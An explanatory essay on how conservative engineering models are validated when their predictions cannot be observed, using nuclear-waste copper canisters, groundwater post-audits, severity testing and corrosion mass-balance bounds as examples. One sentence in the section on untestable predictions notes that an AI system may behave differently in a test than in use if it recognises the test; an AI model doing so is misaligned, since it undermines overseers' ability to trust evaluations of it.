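# Validating conservative safety models whose predictions cannot be checked directly

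## What a conservative model claims, and why some predictions cannot be checked

Sweden and Finland intend to bury their spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters. *Spent Fuel Repository* (2018), by the Swedish waste company SKB, describes a canister nearly five metres long, with a copper shell five centimetres thick around an iron insert. SKB plans to bury 6,000 of them, each packed in clay in a hole nearly 500 metres underground. It requires that no known corrosion process can breach a canister for at least 100,000 years. On 22 October 2026, Finland's government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel, as dpa-AFX reported in *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026). The Finnish regulator's assessment had covered at least 100,000 years and as much as a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety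 assessment* (2026).

Nobody will observe a canister for 100,000 years. In its *Standard Guide for Evaluation of Long-Term Behavior of Materials* (2020), the standards organisation ASTM expects the tests behind such predictions to be comparatively short, for example less than 20 years. A 50-millimetre copper wall lasts 100,000 years only if it loses, on average, no more than half a micrometre a year. At that rate, a 20-year test would remove ten micrometres of copper, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. The test would cover one five-thousandth of the service life, so the rest has to be predicted with a model.

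When engineers cannot check a model's predictions directly, they usually make the model conservative, building it to overstate danger so that any error falls on the safe side. The prediction then only has to be at least as bad as the real outcome. This requirement is weaker than accuracy, but not obviously easier to verify when nobody can observe the outcome.

### Conservative, bounding and best-estimate models

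A conservative model is meant to predict at least as much harm, or at most as much safety, as will really occur. Errors that overstate danger are in the safe direction, and errors that understate it are non-conservative. Calling a model bounding is a stronger claim, because ASTM defines a bounding model as one whose values should always lie above, or always below, those that modellers expect for the effect in question. A best-estimate model is meant to give the most accurate figure, with its uncertainty stated separately.

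*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from the UK nuclear industry's Safety Directors Forum, defines a conservative approach as one whose result should bound the best estimate on the safe side, where analysts know the best estimate. In its example of a worker caught in an accident, the best estimate of the worker's radiation dose might be 15 millisieverts and the conservative figure 60.

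Both definitions compare a model with what analysts expect, not with the truth. Suppose the worker would really receive 150 millisieverts. The figure of 60 would be far too low, but still conservative in the Forum's sense because it is four times the best estimate. A model can therefore meet the working definition of conservatism and still underestimate the risk, which is what people want a conservative model to avoid.

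Reactor engineers have partly moved away from conservative models. Their early licensing calculations combined conservative computer codes with conservative inputs, mostly because data were scarce and the physics was hard to model on the computers of the time. As experiments accumulated, many countries moved towards best estimates with an evaluation of uncertainty, according to D'Auria's (2010) summary, *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*. The current guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still allows either approach or a combination. Experimental data made the move to best estimates possible, but no such data can be obtained for a sealed repository as a whole.

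### The claim as an inequality

Let x stand for one set of service conditions: a temperature, a groundwater chemistry, a length of time. Let Y(x) be the harm that really occurs under those conditions and M(x) the harm that the model predicts. An accurate model keeps the gap |M(x) − Y(x)| small. A conservative model has to satisfy something else:

M(x) ≥ Y(x) for every x in service.

Only the sign of the gap matters here. If the model predicts a lifetime instead of an amount of damage, the inequality reverses, so the predicted lifetime must not exceed the true one.

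A safety decision adds a limit, L. In Sweden the limit is a yearly risk of harm of one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group, and the regulator applies it mainly to the first 100,000 years (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel*). The full argument is then Y ≤ M ≤ L. Anyone who can read the calculation can check that M ≤ L, but the calculation alone cannot establish that Y ≤ M, which is the claim of conservatism.

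Engineers use the word "margin" for both the gap from M to L, which they can calculate, and the gap from Y to M, which nobody will ever know for a canister. The margin from M to L is still useful because Y stays within L if the model's error in the non-conservative direction is smaller than that margin.

The main difficulty is meeting the condition "for every x". Feeding the model the most extreme inputs does not guarantee this, because extreme inputs do not always give extreme outputs. In ASTM's example, waste glass dissolves in groundwater most slowly near pH 7, so an analyst whose credible range runs down to pH 3 would be wrong to assume that pH 3 gives the lower limit of the dissolution rate. An analyst who chose neutral water as a sensible middle value would get the slowest dissolution, which is the non-conservative choice. ASTM also warns against combining extremes that cannot coexist,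 such as large volumes of water at temperatures above the local boiling point.

A model can also break the inequality by leaving a process out. SKB's requirement covers only *known* corrosion processes, whereas the inequality covers all of them. Experts disagree even about which known processes to include. For example, copper exposed to a high flow of sulphide may suffer a form of pitting called micro-galvanic corrosion. According to *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* (2024), SKB and the Finnish company Posiva make an allowance for it, but the Canadian and Swiss waste organisations do not.

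Whether an assumption errs on the safe side also depends on which harm is being considered. The Safety Directors Forum describes accident analyses so pessimistic that they require extra inspections, exposing maintenance workers to real radiation doses to guard against an exaggerated accident. Analysts can easily exaggerate this way without meaning to. If a predicted dose is the product of three uncertain factors, and the analyst sets each at ten times its best estimate, the result is a thousand times the best estimate of the dose.

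### Wrong but safe

Accuracy and direction of error are separate properties, so they can combine in four ways. Suppose corrosion will actually remove 10 millimetres of a canister's 50-millimetre wall in 100,000 years, and four models predict the following depths.

| | Safe direction (M ≥ Y) | Non-conservative (M < Y) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 11 mm | 9 mm |
| **Inaccurate** | 40 mm | 1 mm |

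The model that predicts 40 millimetres is too high by a factor of four, so it describes corrosion poorly, but it is still a safe basis for approving the wall. The model that predicts 9 millimetres is much more accurate. It underestimates the depth, though the printed margin of 41 millimetres easily covers the error. The model that predicts 1 millimetre is dangerous, and its error is harmless here only because the wall is thick. If the true depth had been 60 millimetres and the model had again been ten times too low, it would have predicted 6 millimetres, and a canister that was going to leak would have been approved.

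Real safety assessments contain steps that modellers know to be false in this harmless way. Microbes underground turn sulphate into sulphide, which corrodes copper. The *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* reports that Posiva's model for its licence application assumes they convert all of the sulphate, however slowly they work and whether or not they have enough organic carbon or hydrogen. Microbes cannot convert more than all of it, so this one step can only overestimate how much sulphide they produce.

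A close fit to data is therefore weak evidence that a model is conservative. A curve drawn through the middle of the measurements may be very accurate, but about half of them will still show more damage than it predicts. A poor fit is not evidence against conservatism either, as long as the errors are all overpredictions of damage.

Assuming the worst at every step easily ensures that M ≥ Y, but it may also push M above L, in which case safe designs fail along with unsafe ones. For a safe design, a useful conservative model must give an M between Y and L, but its developers know only L.

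### Four reasons a prediction may be out of reach

Some predictions cannot be checked because the process they describe is too slow. The canister is an extreme case, but much shorter lifetimes can cause the same problem. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out that large dams and reactors may serve for 100 years, and that even if engineers built a full-scale prototype, they would hardly wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting the next one.

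Other events are too rare to test for directly. Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions that one can ask of science but that science cannot answer. In his best-known example, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg estimated that testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent confidence.

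The numbers are so large because the sample needed to detect a small change grows with the inverse square of the change. Weinberg's figures roughly follow this rule. When the dose is about thirty times higher, the experiment needs some 10 million mice. That is a reduction by a factor of about 800, compared with about 900 under the rule.

The proportional model in the same example may be wrong but safe. Weinberg noted indirect evidence, which he called suggestive but not definitive, that the effect of X-rays at low doses grows with the square of the dose. If a squared curve passes through the same doubling point at 30 roentgens, the increase at 150 millirems is 0.0025 per cent, or 1/200 of what the proportional model predicts. The proportional model would then greatly overestimate the effect, which is an error in the safe direction, and no affordable experiment at that dose could reveal it.

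Weinberg treated catastrophic reactor accidents in the same way. Engineers estimate their probability by tracing how failures of individual components could combine, and arrive at figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, during which one accident would occur on average if the estimate is right. The calculation may also be incomplete, because nobody can prove that the analysts have thought of every way a reactor can fail.

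A third obstacle is that the test itself would cause the harm. Weinberg mentions an earthquake that destroys Hoover Dam and floods part of California's Imperial Valley. No one would deliberately cause such a flood to check a model of it. Other tests would be physically easy but unethical. Researchers may not irradiate people to count mutations, so they irradiate mice, and Weinberg warns of serious difficulties in applying the results to people.

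Finally, the system may respond to the test. People, unlike corroding copper, can behave differently when someone is measuring them. Weinberg used the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy had to estimate how Premier Khrushchev would behave, to show how little science can predict about one individual. Any test of Khrushchev's reactions would also have been a move in the crisis. Similarly, an AI system may behave differently in a test than in use if it recognises the test.

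Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. A reply to Weinberg in the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, distinguished questions that science inherently cannot answer from those it cannot answer yet. For questions that science cannot answer yet, a conservative model is a stopgap until data arrive, as it was for parts of reactor safety. Better knowledge of corrosion can improve predictions about a canister in its hundred-thousandth year, but no advance in knowledge will let anyone observe the canister at that age any sooner.

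### What modellers can check instead

Validation checks whether a model's equations are the right ones, which requires comparing the model with independent evidence from the world. It is easily confused with verification, which checks whether the computer solves those equations correctly.

Sweden's radiation regulator wanted to know how much the repository's safety depended on its canisters, so it commissioned a calculation that assumed all 6,000 had already failed on the day the repository closed. SKB had run the same case. Strömberg and colleagues report that the two results agreed closely, with peak doses of around one millisievert a year, close to natural background radiation. That agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that the clay and rock were modelled correctly, because two programs that share a mistaken assumption about groundwater would agree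 just as closely.

Full validation is not possible here because, as ASTM states, the timescale of disposal "precludes direct validation of predictions". ASTM therefore uses the word "validation" sparingly. It asks instead for confidence based on a detailed understanding of the mechanism, outside review, and comparison with laboratory tests, field tests and similar old materials, one process at a time. Philosophers of science have disputed whether this should count as validation.

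ASTM's guide also supplies a vocabulary for the tests themselves.

| Kind of test | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Attribute test | Properties that the model needs as inputs and that do not depend on the surroundings, such as density |
| Characterization test | The mechanism of change, and how strongly temperature, chemistry and other conditions affect it |
| Accelerated test | A faster or more advanced reaction than service conditions would give |
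| Service condition test | Behaviour under conditions within the range expected in service |
| In-situ test | Behaviour underground, in rock that represents the repository |
| Test of an analogue | The condition of an old or natural material similar enough to teach something about the new one |
| Confirmation test | Results that modellers kept out of the model's construction, for comparison with its predictions |

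Only the confirmation test is independent by definition. A model will naturally agree with the data its makers used to set its parameters, so that agreement gives little reason to trust it elsewhere. ASTM also rules out drawing a line through the results of a short test and extending it by 100,000 years. Modellers should instead use the results to set the rates in equations that describe the mechanism, then use those equations to make the long-term prediction. The prediction is then only as reliable as the assumption that the same mechanism continues to operate.

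These results feed into safety cases and performance assessments. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A performance assessment is the quantitative part of a repository's safety case, in which analysts link models of the canister, the clay and the rock to predict a radiation dose and compare it with the legal limit. Researchers can compare a model of a single corrosion process with an experiment, but the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* says performance assessment models are difficult or impossible to validate in that way. It also says their conservative assumptions inevitably overpredict corrosion. That is true if the model includes every important process and every assumption errs in the safe direction, but both conditions are in question.

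Checking can continue after a repository opens, and ASTM expects operators to monitor the actual materials underground until it closes. dpa-AFX reports that this period should last about a hundred years in Finland, which is a thousandth of the time the copper has to last.

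## Can a model be wrong, safe and still unverified?

A model that predicts 40 millimetres of copper corrosion where 10 will occur is wrong but safe. It is also unverified, because nobody can show today how much the copper will corrode. A dangerous model can be just as unverified, and the two may look alike until harm occurs, so the practical problem is to find evidence that distinguishes them.

### The argument that validation is impossible

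The best-known objection to validating such models comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994). In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, they concluded that "verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible". They use "verification" to mean proving that a model is true, not just checking its code.

The argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result, but natural systems are open. The paper gives the example of a writer who promises to stay home and revise a manuscript if it rains. It rains, but the writer is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it didn't allow for such an event.

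A groundwater model is incomplete in a similar way. It needs the permeability of the rock everywhere, but engineers measure permeability at only a few points, usually on volumes much smaller than the model's blocks, which may be metres or kilometres across. More drilling would not solve this. Engineers would have to dig out the whole region to know every value perfectly, and even closely spaced holes can change how water moves through the rock.

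Different models can also fit the same data. In a simple model of steady groundwater flow, for example, the water levels in wells depend on the ratio of the rain soaking into the ground to the permeability of the rock. A modeller who sets both at double or half their true values will still reproduce every water level, but will predict double or half the true flow. A good fit therefore does not even show whether the predicted flow is too high or too low.

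A good fit to the data cannot prove that a model is right. Inferring that the model is right because its predictions match the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a writer stays home to revise a paper whenever it rains, finding the writer at home does not prove that it is raining, because the writer may also stay home on a sunny day. Oreskes and colleagues call a match "confirmation", which is a matter of degree. More numerous and more varied observations make it more probable that the idea behind the model is sound.

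The logic is hard to fault, but the paper accepts that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. The argument therefore counts against the law of gravity as much as against a repository model, and people rely on that law anyway. Repository models are more doubtful because they extrapolate so far, and groundwater modellers have some experience of how accurate extrapolations prove to be.

### Groundwater predictions that failed

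The hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft wrote in 1992 that groundwater models cannot be validated. Some of their evidence came from post-audits, which compare a model's prediction with what happened at the site years later. A significant fraction of the audited models had predicted poorly because their makers had the wrong basic picture of the system, as Lanyon, Davy and colleagues recount in *White paper essays on model validation* (2024), a report for SKB.

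Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which no model had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, modellers had calibrated their model (adjusted its inputs until it matched the data) on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five audits are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a model can match past data well and still predict the future inaccurately.

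The hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied that some of these failures did not come from the models themselves. Nobody builds a groundwater model to forecast the climate or how much water people will pump, and with the right values for both it may predict well. This is a fair defence of the equations but not of a safety claim, because the inequality M ≥ Y has to hold under the conditions that actually occur, regardless of who was responsible for forecasting them.

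Lanyon and colleagues also describe surprises at two American repository sites, both in the non-conservative direction. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, experts thought brine could not flow through the salt into the disposal caverns, until someone observed it happening. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, experts gave little weight to fast flow through fractures above the water table. Researchers then found that the underground tunnels contained chlorine-36 from nuclear bomb tests, which meant some water had come down from the surface within decades.

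### Validation for a stated decision

Regulators have to approve or refuse a repository without certainty. NRC/SKI's *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), a white paper by staff of the American and Swedish nuclear regulators and an American research centre, states that full scientific validation is impossible in practice. Under its more limited standard, a model needs an adequate scientific basis and enough accuracy for its intended use. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much the safety case relies on the model.

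The white paper proposes a strategy of six steps for the company that wants to build the repository:

1. Decide how to show that the repository meets the safety limit, including how much each barrier must contribute.
2. Decide how much confidence each model therefore needs.
3. Review the evidence that already exists for the model.
4. Compare that evidence with the goal. If it is sufficient, document it and stop.
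5. If it is insufficient, consider relying less on that barrier, and return to step 1.
6. Otherwise, gather more evidence and compare again.

Suppose an assessment relies on a very stable canister because radionuclide transport through the rock is hard to predict. If the evidence for the canister is weak, the company can do more corrosion research or rely more on the rock to hold radionuclides back. It can also leave a helpful barrier out of the calculation, which is often the easiest way to be conservative because the company then doesn't have to validate a model of that barrier.

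NRC/SKI treat conservatism as a claim that needs its own evidence. They note that people usually judge the degree of conservatism qualitatively. If a model is supposed to overestimate a repository's impact, they advise modellers to design tests or proofs to check whether it does.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to this kind of standard. If "adequate" means adequate for complying with the regulations, they wrote, someone still has to show that the regulations are adequate. Another weakness of the strategy is that the company sets its own goals for confidence and is the first to judge whether it has met them. The regulator checks that judgement later, but the white paper gives no numerical criterion for doing so.

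### A blind test of the pragmatic approach

Lanyon and colleagues develop a similar idea, "pragmatic validation". Modellers ask whether a model is good enough for a particular use, instead of trying to prove that it is true. They state that use and the error they can accept, predict the result of an experiment without seeing it, and submit the whole process to sceptical review. On this view, even a physically impossible bounding calculation may be adequate if it serves the decision.

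SKB has since tried the approach in an exercise that *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2* (Finsterle, 2026) reviews. Four teams received laser scans of the two faces of a natural fracture in a block of Swedish rock about 20 centimetres across. The organisers withheld the measured flows and asked the teams to predict how much water would flow through the fracture as a press squeezed it shut. Most models correctly predicted that flow would fall steeply as the load rose, but they overpredicted the flow by one to several orders of magnitude.

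The teams had not said beforehand how large an error they would accept. Their verdicts on their own models ranged from successful validation to fundamental failure, and Finsterle found that none of the teams had stated a standard for its verdict. Three of the four teams concluded that their models needed changes or further calibration. Fitting a model to the measured flows greatly reduced the errors, but those measurements could no longer be used to test that model independently.

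The teams were aiming for accuracy. For a repository, however, predicting too much water is generally a safe error, because water carries corrosive substances to the canisters and radionuclides away from them. If the teams had presented their predictions as upper bounds, most would have passed.

The models apparently started with too wide a gap between the fracture faces, and a pass would have hidden this error. Finsterle notes that too wide a gap may also make a model insensitive to channelling, the concentration of flow into a few narrow paths. Modellers need to understand channelling to predict how fast radionuclides travel. The same error could therefore make a model conservative about the amount of water but not about the travel time.

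### What changes when the claim is one-sided

A bound is easier to support than an accurate prediction, because the evidence only has to exclude true values on the dangerous side.

It also matters less that several models fit the same data. In the groundwater example, modellers do not need to know which pair of values is right if even the highest credible flow would be acceptable. They can use the highest prediction from all the models that fit. This protects only against possibilities that someone has modelled, and the models may share a mistake. In SKB's exercise, the teams worked from the same scans, and most erred in the same direction.

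A bound is also simple to refute in principle, because one reliable observation above it, under conditions it is meant to cover, shows that it is false. No number of observations below it can prove it true. In practice, people can disagree about whether an observation is reliable and which conditions the bound covers. In SKB's exercise, for example, one team predicted less flow than the experiment produced when the block had just been reassembled and carried no load. Finsterle suspects that the two halves were misaligned. Someone defending that prediction as a bound could say that it never covered misaligned fractures, and a critic could answer that the faces of natural fractures shift too.

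Conservatism in one part of a model can hide a non-conservative error in another. Suppose a model assumes ten times the true supply of sulphide, but only a quarter of the true damage that each unit of sulphide does to copper. It will overpredict corrosion by a factor of 2.5. If modellers later correct only the sulphide supply, the model will underpredict corrosion by a factor of four.

A large overprediction in a test is also ambiguous evidence of safety. The model may have the wrong mechanism, in which case its margin in service is unknown. NRC/SKI describe a standard check for a wrong mechanism, using an experiment on radionuclides moving through clay. Modellers examine the differences between prediction and measurement in sequence, and they accept the model's structure if the differences look random and reject it if each one resembles the one before.

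A conservative model will tend to fail this check by design, because its errors should all have the same sign. Its makers need to explain the gap between its predictions and the data another way. They could identify the assumption that causes the overprediction, replace it with a realistic one, and see whether the model then fits. If it does, they have some reason to think they understand the margin. If a large gap remains, something the model leaves out is protecting the material, and they do not know how long that protection will last.

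### A protective film that fails in year 5,000

In an invented example, a model predicts that a metal will lose 1 micrometre (µm) a year. In reality, a thin film protects the metal, which loses only 0.01 µm a year until the film fails in year 5,000 and 100 µm a year after that. The model is conservative until the film fails, then underestimates the rate of loss by a factor of 100.

| Year | Predicted depth | True depth | Predicted ÷ true |
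|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 µm | 0.2 µm | 100 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 µm | 50 µm | 100 |
| 5,050 | 5,050 µm | 5,050 µm | 1 |
| 5,500 | 5,500 µm | 50,050 µm | 0.11 |

After year 5,000, the true depth in year t is 50 + 100(t − 5,000) µm and the predicted depth is t µm. The two are equal at t = 5,050. After that, the model is non-conservative, and the gap widens by 99 µm a year.

Suppose the metal is a wall 50 millimetres thick that has to last 10,000 years. The model predicts a loss of 10 millimetres, leaving a calculated margin of 40 millimetres. But corrosion penetrates the wall in about year 5,500. Engineers could have run 250 consecutive 20-year tests before the film failed, and every test would have shown the model overpredicting corrosion a hundredfold.

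The hundredfold margin came entirely from the film, which the model leaves out, so the margin disappeared with the film. Many real alloys corrode slowly because of similar films. The 20-year result is equally consistent with a film that lasts forever and one that fails in year 5,000, so this is again the problem of several models fitting the same data. A bound derived from a physical limit, such as how much corrosive material can reach the metal, would not depend on the film.

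### Whether the test could have failed

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. The evidence in this example is flawed because it does not come from a severe test.

How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested, so the same 20-year result can be strong evidence for one claim and useless for another. For example, one claim is that the metal loses no more than 1 µm a year while its film is intact. If that were false, the metal would have lost more than 20 µm during the test, but the measured loss was 0.2 µm. Any reasonable instrument can distinguish these amounts, so the test was severe and the claim has good support.

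The engineers need a different claim to hold, that the metal will lose no more than 10 millimetres in 10,000 years. In the example this claim is false, but the test still passed, as it would have for any film that lasted longer than 20 years. The result therefore gives the long-term claim almost no support, and would have given it no more even if the model had overpredicted the loss a thousandfold.

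The severity of a test can sometimes be calculated. Suppose that films fail at random, after 5,000 years on average. A single specimen then has a 99.6 per cent chance of keeping its film through a 20-year test, so testing one specimen would almost always miss the problem. With 750 specimens, the chance that every film survives is only about 5 per cent. If all 750 did survive, engineers would have good evidence that the average life is longer than 5,000 years. This works only if failures are random. If every film fails in year 5,000 because it slowly loses some ingredient, testing 750 specimens for 20 years provides no more evidence than testing one.

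A better test would target the way the claim might be false. Engineers could scrape the film off a specimen and measure how much metal it loses. If the film did not grow back, the bare metal in the example would lose about 2 µm in the first week, while the model allows only 0.02 µm. The engineers would learn within days that their bound depends on the film and that they need separate evidence of how long the film lasts. But a film that grows back in today's water might still fail in the water of year 5,000, so they would have to repeat the test in every water chemistry they expect.

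Researchers working on Yucca Mountain argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to compliance wastes resources and may lead people to reject adequate models. Oreskes and colleagues answered that varied tests give important support to the idea behind a model, and that failed tests help to show where it stops working. Mayo's criterion supports their answer whenever the unusual conditions could expose a mechanism that ordinary tests would miss.

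Modellers rarely know how severe their tests are. NRC/SKI describe a statistical method for deciding whether a model's error is negligible. Its developers applied it to a trench experiment at Las Cruces, New Mexico, and noted that it could not give the probability of accepting a false model. A test is severe only if that probability is low, and in the 20-year film test it is close to 1. To calculate it, modellers need a list of the ways the model could be false, and the engineers in the example would have left out film failure if they did not know the film was there.

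## Bounds derived from theory

Some bounds rest on a law of nature rather than on short tests. For example, a given amount of oxygen can corrode only so much copper, however fast it reacts. Engineers who know how much oxygen there is can therefore calculate an upper limit on the total damage without knowing the rate of corrosion.

### The oxygen trapped with a canister

At the depth of a repository, groundwater contains no dissolved oxygen. The only oxygen available is what workers seal in, according to the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, and most of it is air in the pores of the clay. In the worst case, all of it attacks the copper:

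4Cu + O₂ → 2Cu₂O

Each mole of oxygen then consumes four moles of copper, and a mole of copper occupies 7.1 cubic centimetres. If the loss is even over the whole canister,

depth = 4 × (moles of O₂) × 7.1 cm³ ÷ (surface area).

One hundred moles of oxygen, the amount in about 11 cubic metres of air, can corrode 2,840 cubic centimetres of copper. On a canister with a surface area of 17.7 square metres, that is an even layer 0.16 millimetres deep, out of a wall 50 millimetres thick. Corroding the whole wall evenly would take about 31,000 moles of oxygen, or roughly a tonne. Waste organisations that count only the oxygen in the clay around the canister get a depth of about 0.1 millimetres. Organisations differ on how much to add for the air in the tunnels above.

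The choice of reaction is also conservative. Copper can form a different oxide, CuO, but each oxygen molecule would then consume two copper atoms instead of four, which would halve the depth.

However, conservation of mass limits only the volume of copper lost, not where the loss occurs. The same 2,840 cubic centimetres could come from a single hole 27 centimetres across that goes through the wall. To rule out a leak, engineers also need experimental evidence that oxygen attacks copper fairly evenly.

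SKB's allowance for uneven attack has changed as this evidence has grown. According to the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, SKB multiplied the average depth by 25 in 1978 and by 5 in later assessments. It now adds 0.05 millimetres for roughness, because copper in realistic tests roughened without forming distinct pits. Applied to the 0.16 millimetres above, these allowances give maximum depths of 4, 0.8 and 0.21 millimetres. All three are small compared with SKB's wall, but the first would exceed the 3-millimetre copper coating in some other designs, so the safety claim for those designs depends much more on the experiments than on the law.

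### Comparing the bound with a detailed model

A reactive-transport model simulates chemicals moving through the clay and reacting on the way. Minerals, microbes and steel in the tunnels consume some of the oxygen in the model, so less reaches the copper. If 40 of the 100 moles reached it, for instance, the predicted depth would be 0.064 millimetres. The simple bound is about 0.1 millimetres deeper, and this difference is an estimate of how conservative it is.

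The detailed model is more realistic but harder to defend as a bound, because it needs a rate for every competing reaction. If modellers overestimate how fast microbes use oxygen, they will underestimate corrosion. The mass balance needs none of these rates, and it predicts only 0.1 millimetres more corrosion in a wall 50 millimetres thick. *Approaches to modelling canister corrosion* (Pekala, Pont and Idiart, 2025) describes a range of models for copper, from simple balance calculations to three-dimensional reactive transport. Modellers choose among them according to how much they know and how cautious the assessment has to be.

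Theory and extrapolated data can give very different answers. In an early British assessment of steel containers, also described in the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, researchers predicted the depth of uniform corrosion over 1,000 years in two ways. Extrapolating measured rates gave 20 millimetres, while a model of the reactions and transport gave 216. The model did not include the cooling of the container or the protection that corrosion products give the steel. The measured rates presumably reflected some of that protection, so the lower figure depended on the protection lasting 1,000 years.

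### Limiting the supply of sulphide

Once the oxygen has gone, the main threat to the copper is sulphide. Groundwater keeps bringing more of it, so there is no fixed stock to count. Modellers limit the rate of supply instead. Each sulphide ion consumes two copper atoms:

2Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

To reach the canister, sulphide has to diffuse through bentonite, the dense clay packed around it. Diffusion is fastest when the difference in concentration across the clay is greatest. This happens when the copper consumes sulphide as soon as it arrives, which keeps the concentration at the metal surface at zero. For a flat layer of clay, the flux J (the amount arriving per unit area per second) therefore satisfies

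J ≤ D × c ÷ L,

where c is the concentration in the groundwater, L is the thickness of the clay and D measures how easily sulphide diffuses through it. In the long run, copper cannot corrode faster than this supply allows, however readily it reacts.

The *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction* gives typical fluxes for intact clay and clay partly eroded by water. Multiplying each flux by 2 × 7.1 cm³ and by the time in seconds gives the depth of copper lost.

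| Condition of the clay | Flux (mol per cm² per second) | Loss in 100,000 years | Loss in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, low end | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00045 mm | 0.0045 mm |
| Intact, high end; eroded, low end | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.045 mm | 0.45 mm |
| Eroded, high end | 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.5 mm | 45 mm |

While the clay is intact, sulphide removes less than half a millimetre of the canister in a million years. But dilute water, such as meltwater from a future ice sheet, could slowly carry the clay away. Water could then flow to the canister and bring sulphide about a hundred times faster.

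Some canisters could then fail within a million years. Posiva counts only 32 millimetres of its copper wall, after deductions for machining, flaws and handling damage. It also doubles the corrosion where microbes might grow on the copper. With the highest flux in the table, these two allowances give a canister life of about 360,000 years. In Posiva's own calculation for eroded clay, which also rests on cautious assumptions about how much sulphide dissolves, the first canister fails after 280,000 years and another 40 to 60 of the 3,304 fail within a million years.

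The limit on supply is valid for both kinds of clay. The condition of the clay is an input that changes, and modellers have no law from which to calculate how much clay will remain. Benbow (2011) found in *Analysis of barrier performance*, a study for the Swedish regulator, that erosion also makes the corrosion uneven because more sulphide reaches some parts of the canister than others. The average corrosion depth is then less than the maximum depth.

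The concentration of sulphide is another uncertain input. The first Swedish assessment, in 1978, assumed 7 milligrams per litre. *An update of the state-of-the-art report on the corrosion of copper* (King, Lilja and colleagues, 2010) gives an expected range of 0 to 0.3 milligrams per litre for Forsmark, the Swedish site. The supply of sulphide is proportional to its concentration, so the older figure would overstate corrosion more than twentyfold if the newer range is right.

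Posiva assumes that microbes convert all the sulphate to sulphide, which allows for any sulphide they add to the water. But Posiva then caps the dissolved sulphide, because iron minerals remove some of it. The cap lowers the predicted corrosion, so unlike the assumption about microbes, it could make the model underestimate corrosion. The appropriate cap depends on which iron sulphide forms, and the solubilities of the possible minerals differ by many orders of magnitude. Posiva therefore repeated the calculation for almost complete removal of sulphide and for two higher caps.

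### When the worst inputs do not give the worst result

These bounds work because more oxygen or sulphide always means more corrosion. In general, modellers have to show that the output is monotonic, meaning that it moves in a known direction as each input rises, over the input's whole range and whatever the values of the other inputs. A single calculation with every input at its harmful end then gives the worst case. Without monotonicity, the worst case may lie in the middle of a range, so even calculating every combination of extremes may miss it.

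The dissolution rate of ASTM's waste glass is non-monotonic in pH, with a minimum near pH 7. Suppose the rate is 10 units at pH 3, 1 unit at pH 7 and 5 units at pH 10. An analyst who checks only pH 3 and pH 10 will find the fastest rate but not the slowest. If the rate instead peaked near pH 7, the same two checks would miss the fastest rate, and the supposed bound would be non-conservative.

Models of corrosion at Yucca Mountain have a peak of this kind. The metal corrodes faster as it gets hotter, but only while it is wet, and many of the models assume that no liquid water can exist on a container above about 120 to 140 °C. Corrosion is therefore fastest just below the temperature at which the surface dries. The containers were expected to reach 200 °C or more, so an analyst who chose the highest temperature as the worst case would predict no corrosion.

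The analyst could try to fix this by assuming that the container is both wet and at 200 °C. ASTM advises against such contradictory combinations. If corrosion increases with both heat and water, the result is still an upper bound, since it exceeds any corrosion that can really occur. But it may be so high that engineers reject a safe design or prepare for an impossible event.

The US Department of Energy faced this problem with earthquakes at Yucca Mountain, according to the transcript of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Board Meeting* (2005). The board, an independent federal body that reviewed the department's work, had criticised some of the department's estimates as physically unrealistic. The department agreed that its figures for the rarest shaking, with a yearly probability below one in a million, might be physically impossible. It then began studying how strong the shaking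 could be.

Exaggerating uncertainty can also make a risk look smaller. Suppose a failed container causes a dose of 1 unit a year for 1,000 years, and analysts believe it will fail at some unknown time within 10,000 years. In a typical year of that period, the average predicted dose is 0.1 units. If they cautiously widen the period to 100,000 years, the average falls to 0.01 units, although the container is no safer. Engineers call this risk dilution. It matters when the legal limit applies to the average dose, as it did at Yucca Mountain. Abe Van Luik, a policy adviser at the department, told the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board that the regulator had warned the department about risk dilution.

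### Safe for one danger, unsafe for another

The department's model assumed that the groundwater beyond the repository was oxidising (rich in oxygen) along the whole path. This is the more harmful case for technetium, a radioactive element that contributed much of the predicted dose, because technetium hardly sticks to rock in oxidising water. In reducing water, which lacks oxygen, it could stick up to 10,000 times more strongly. Some wells near the repository appeared to contain reducing water, but the department left its effect out of the model.

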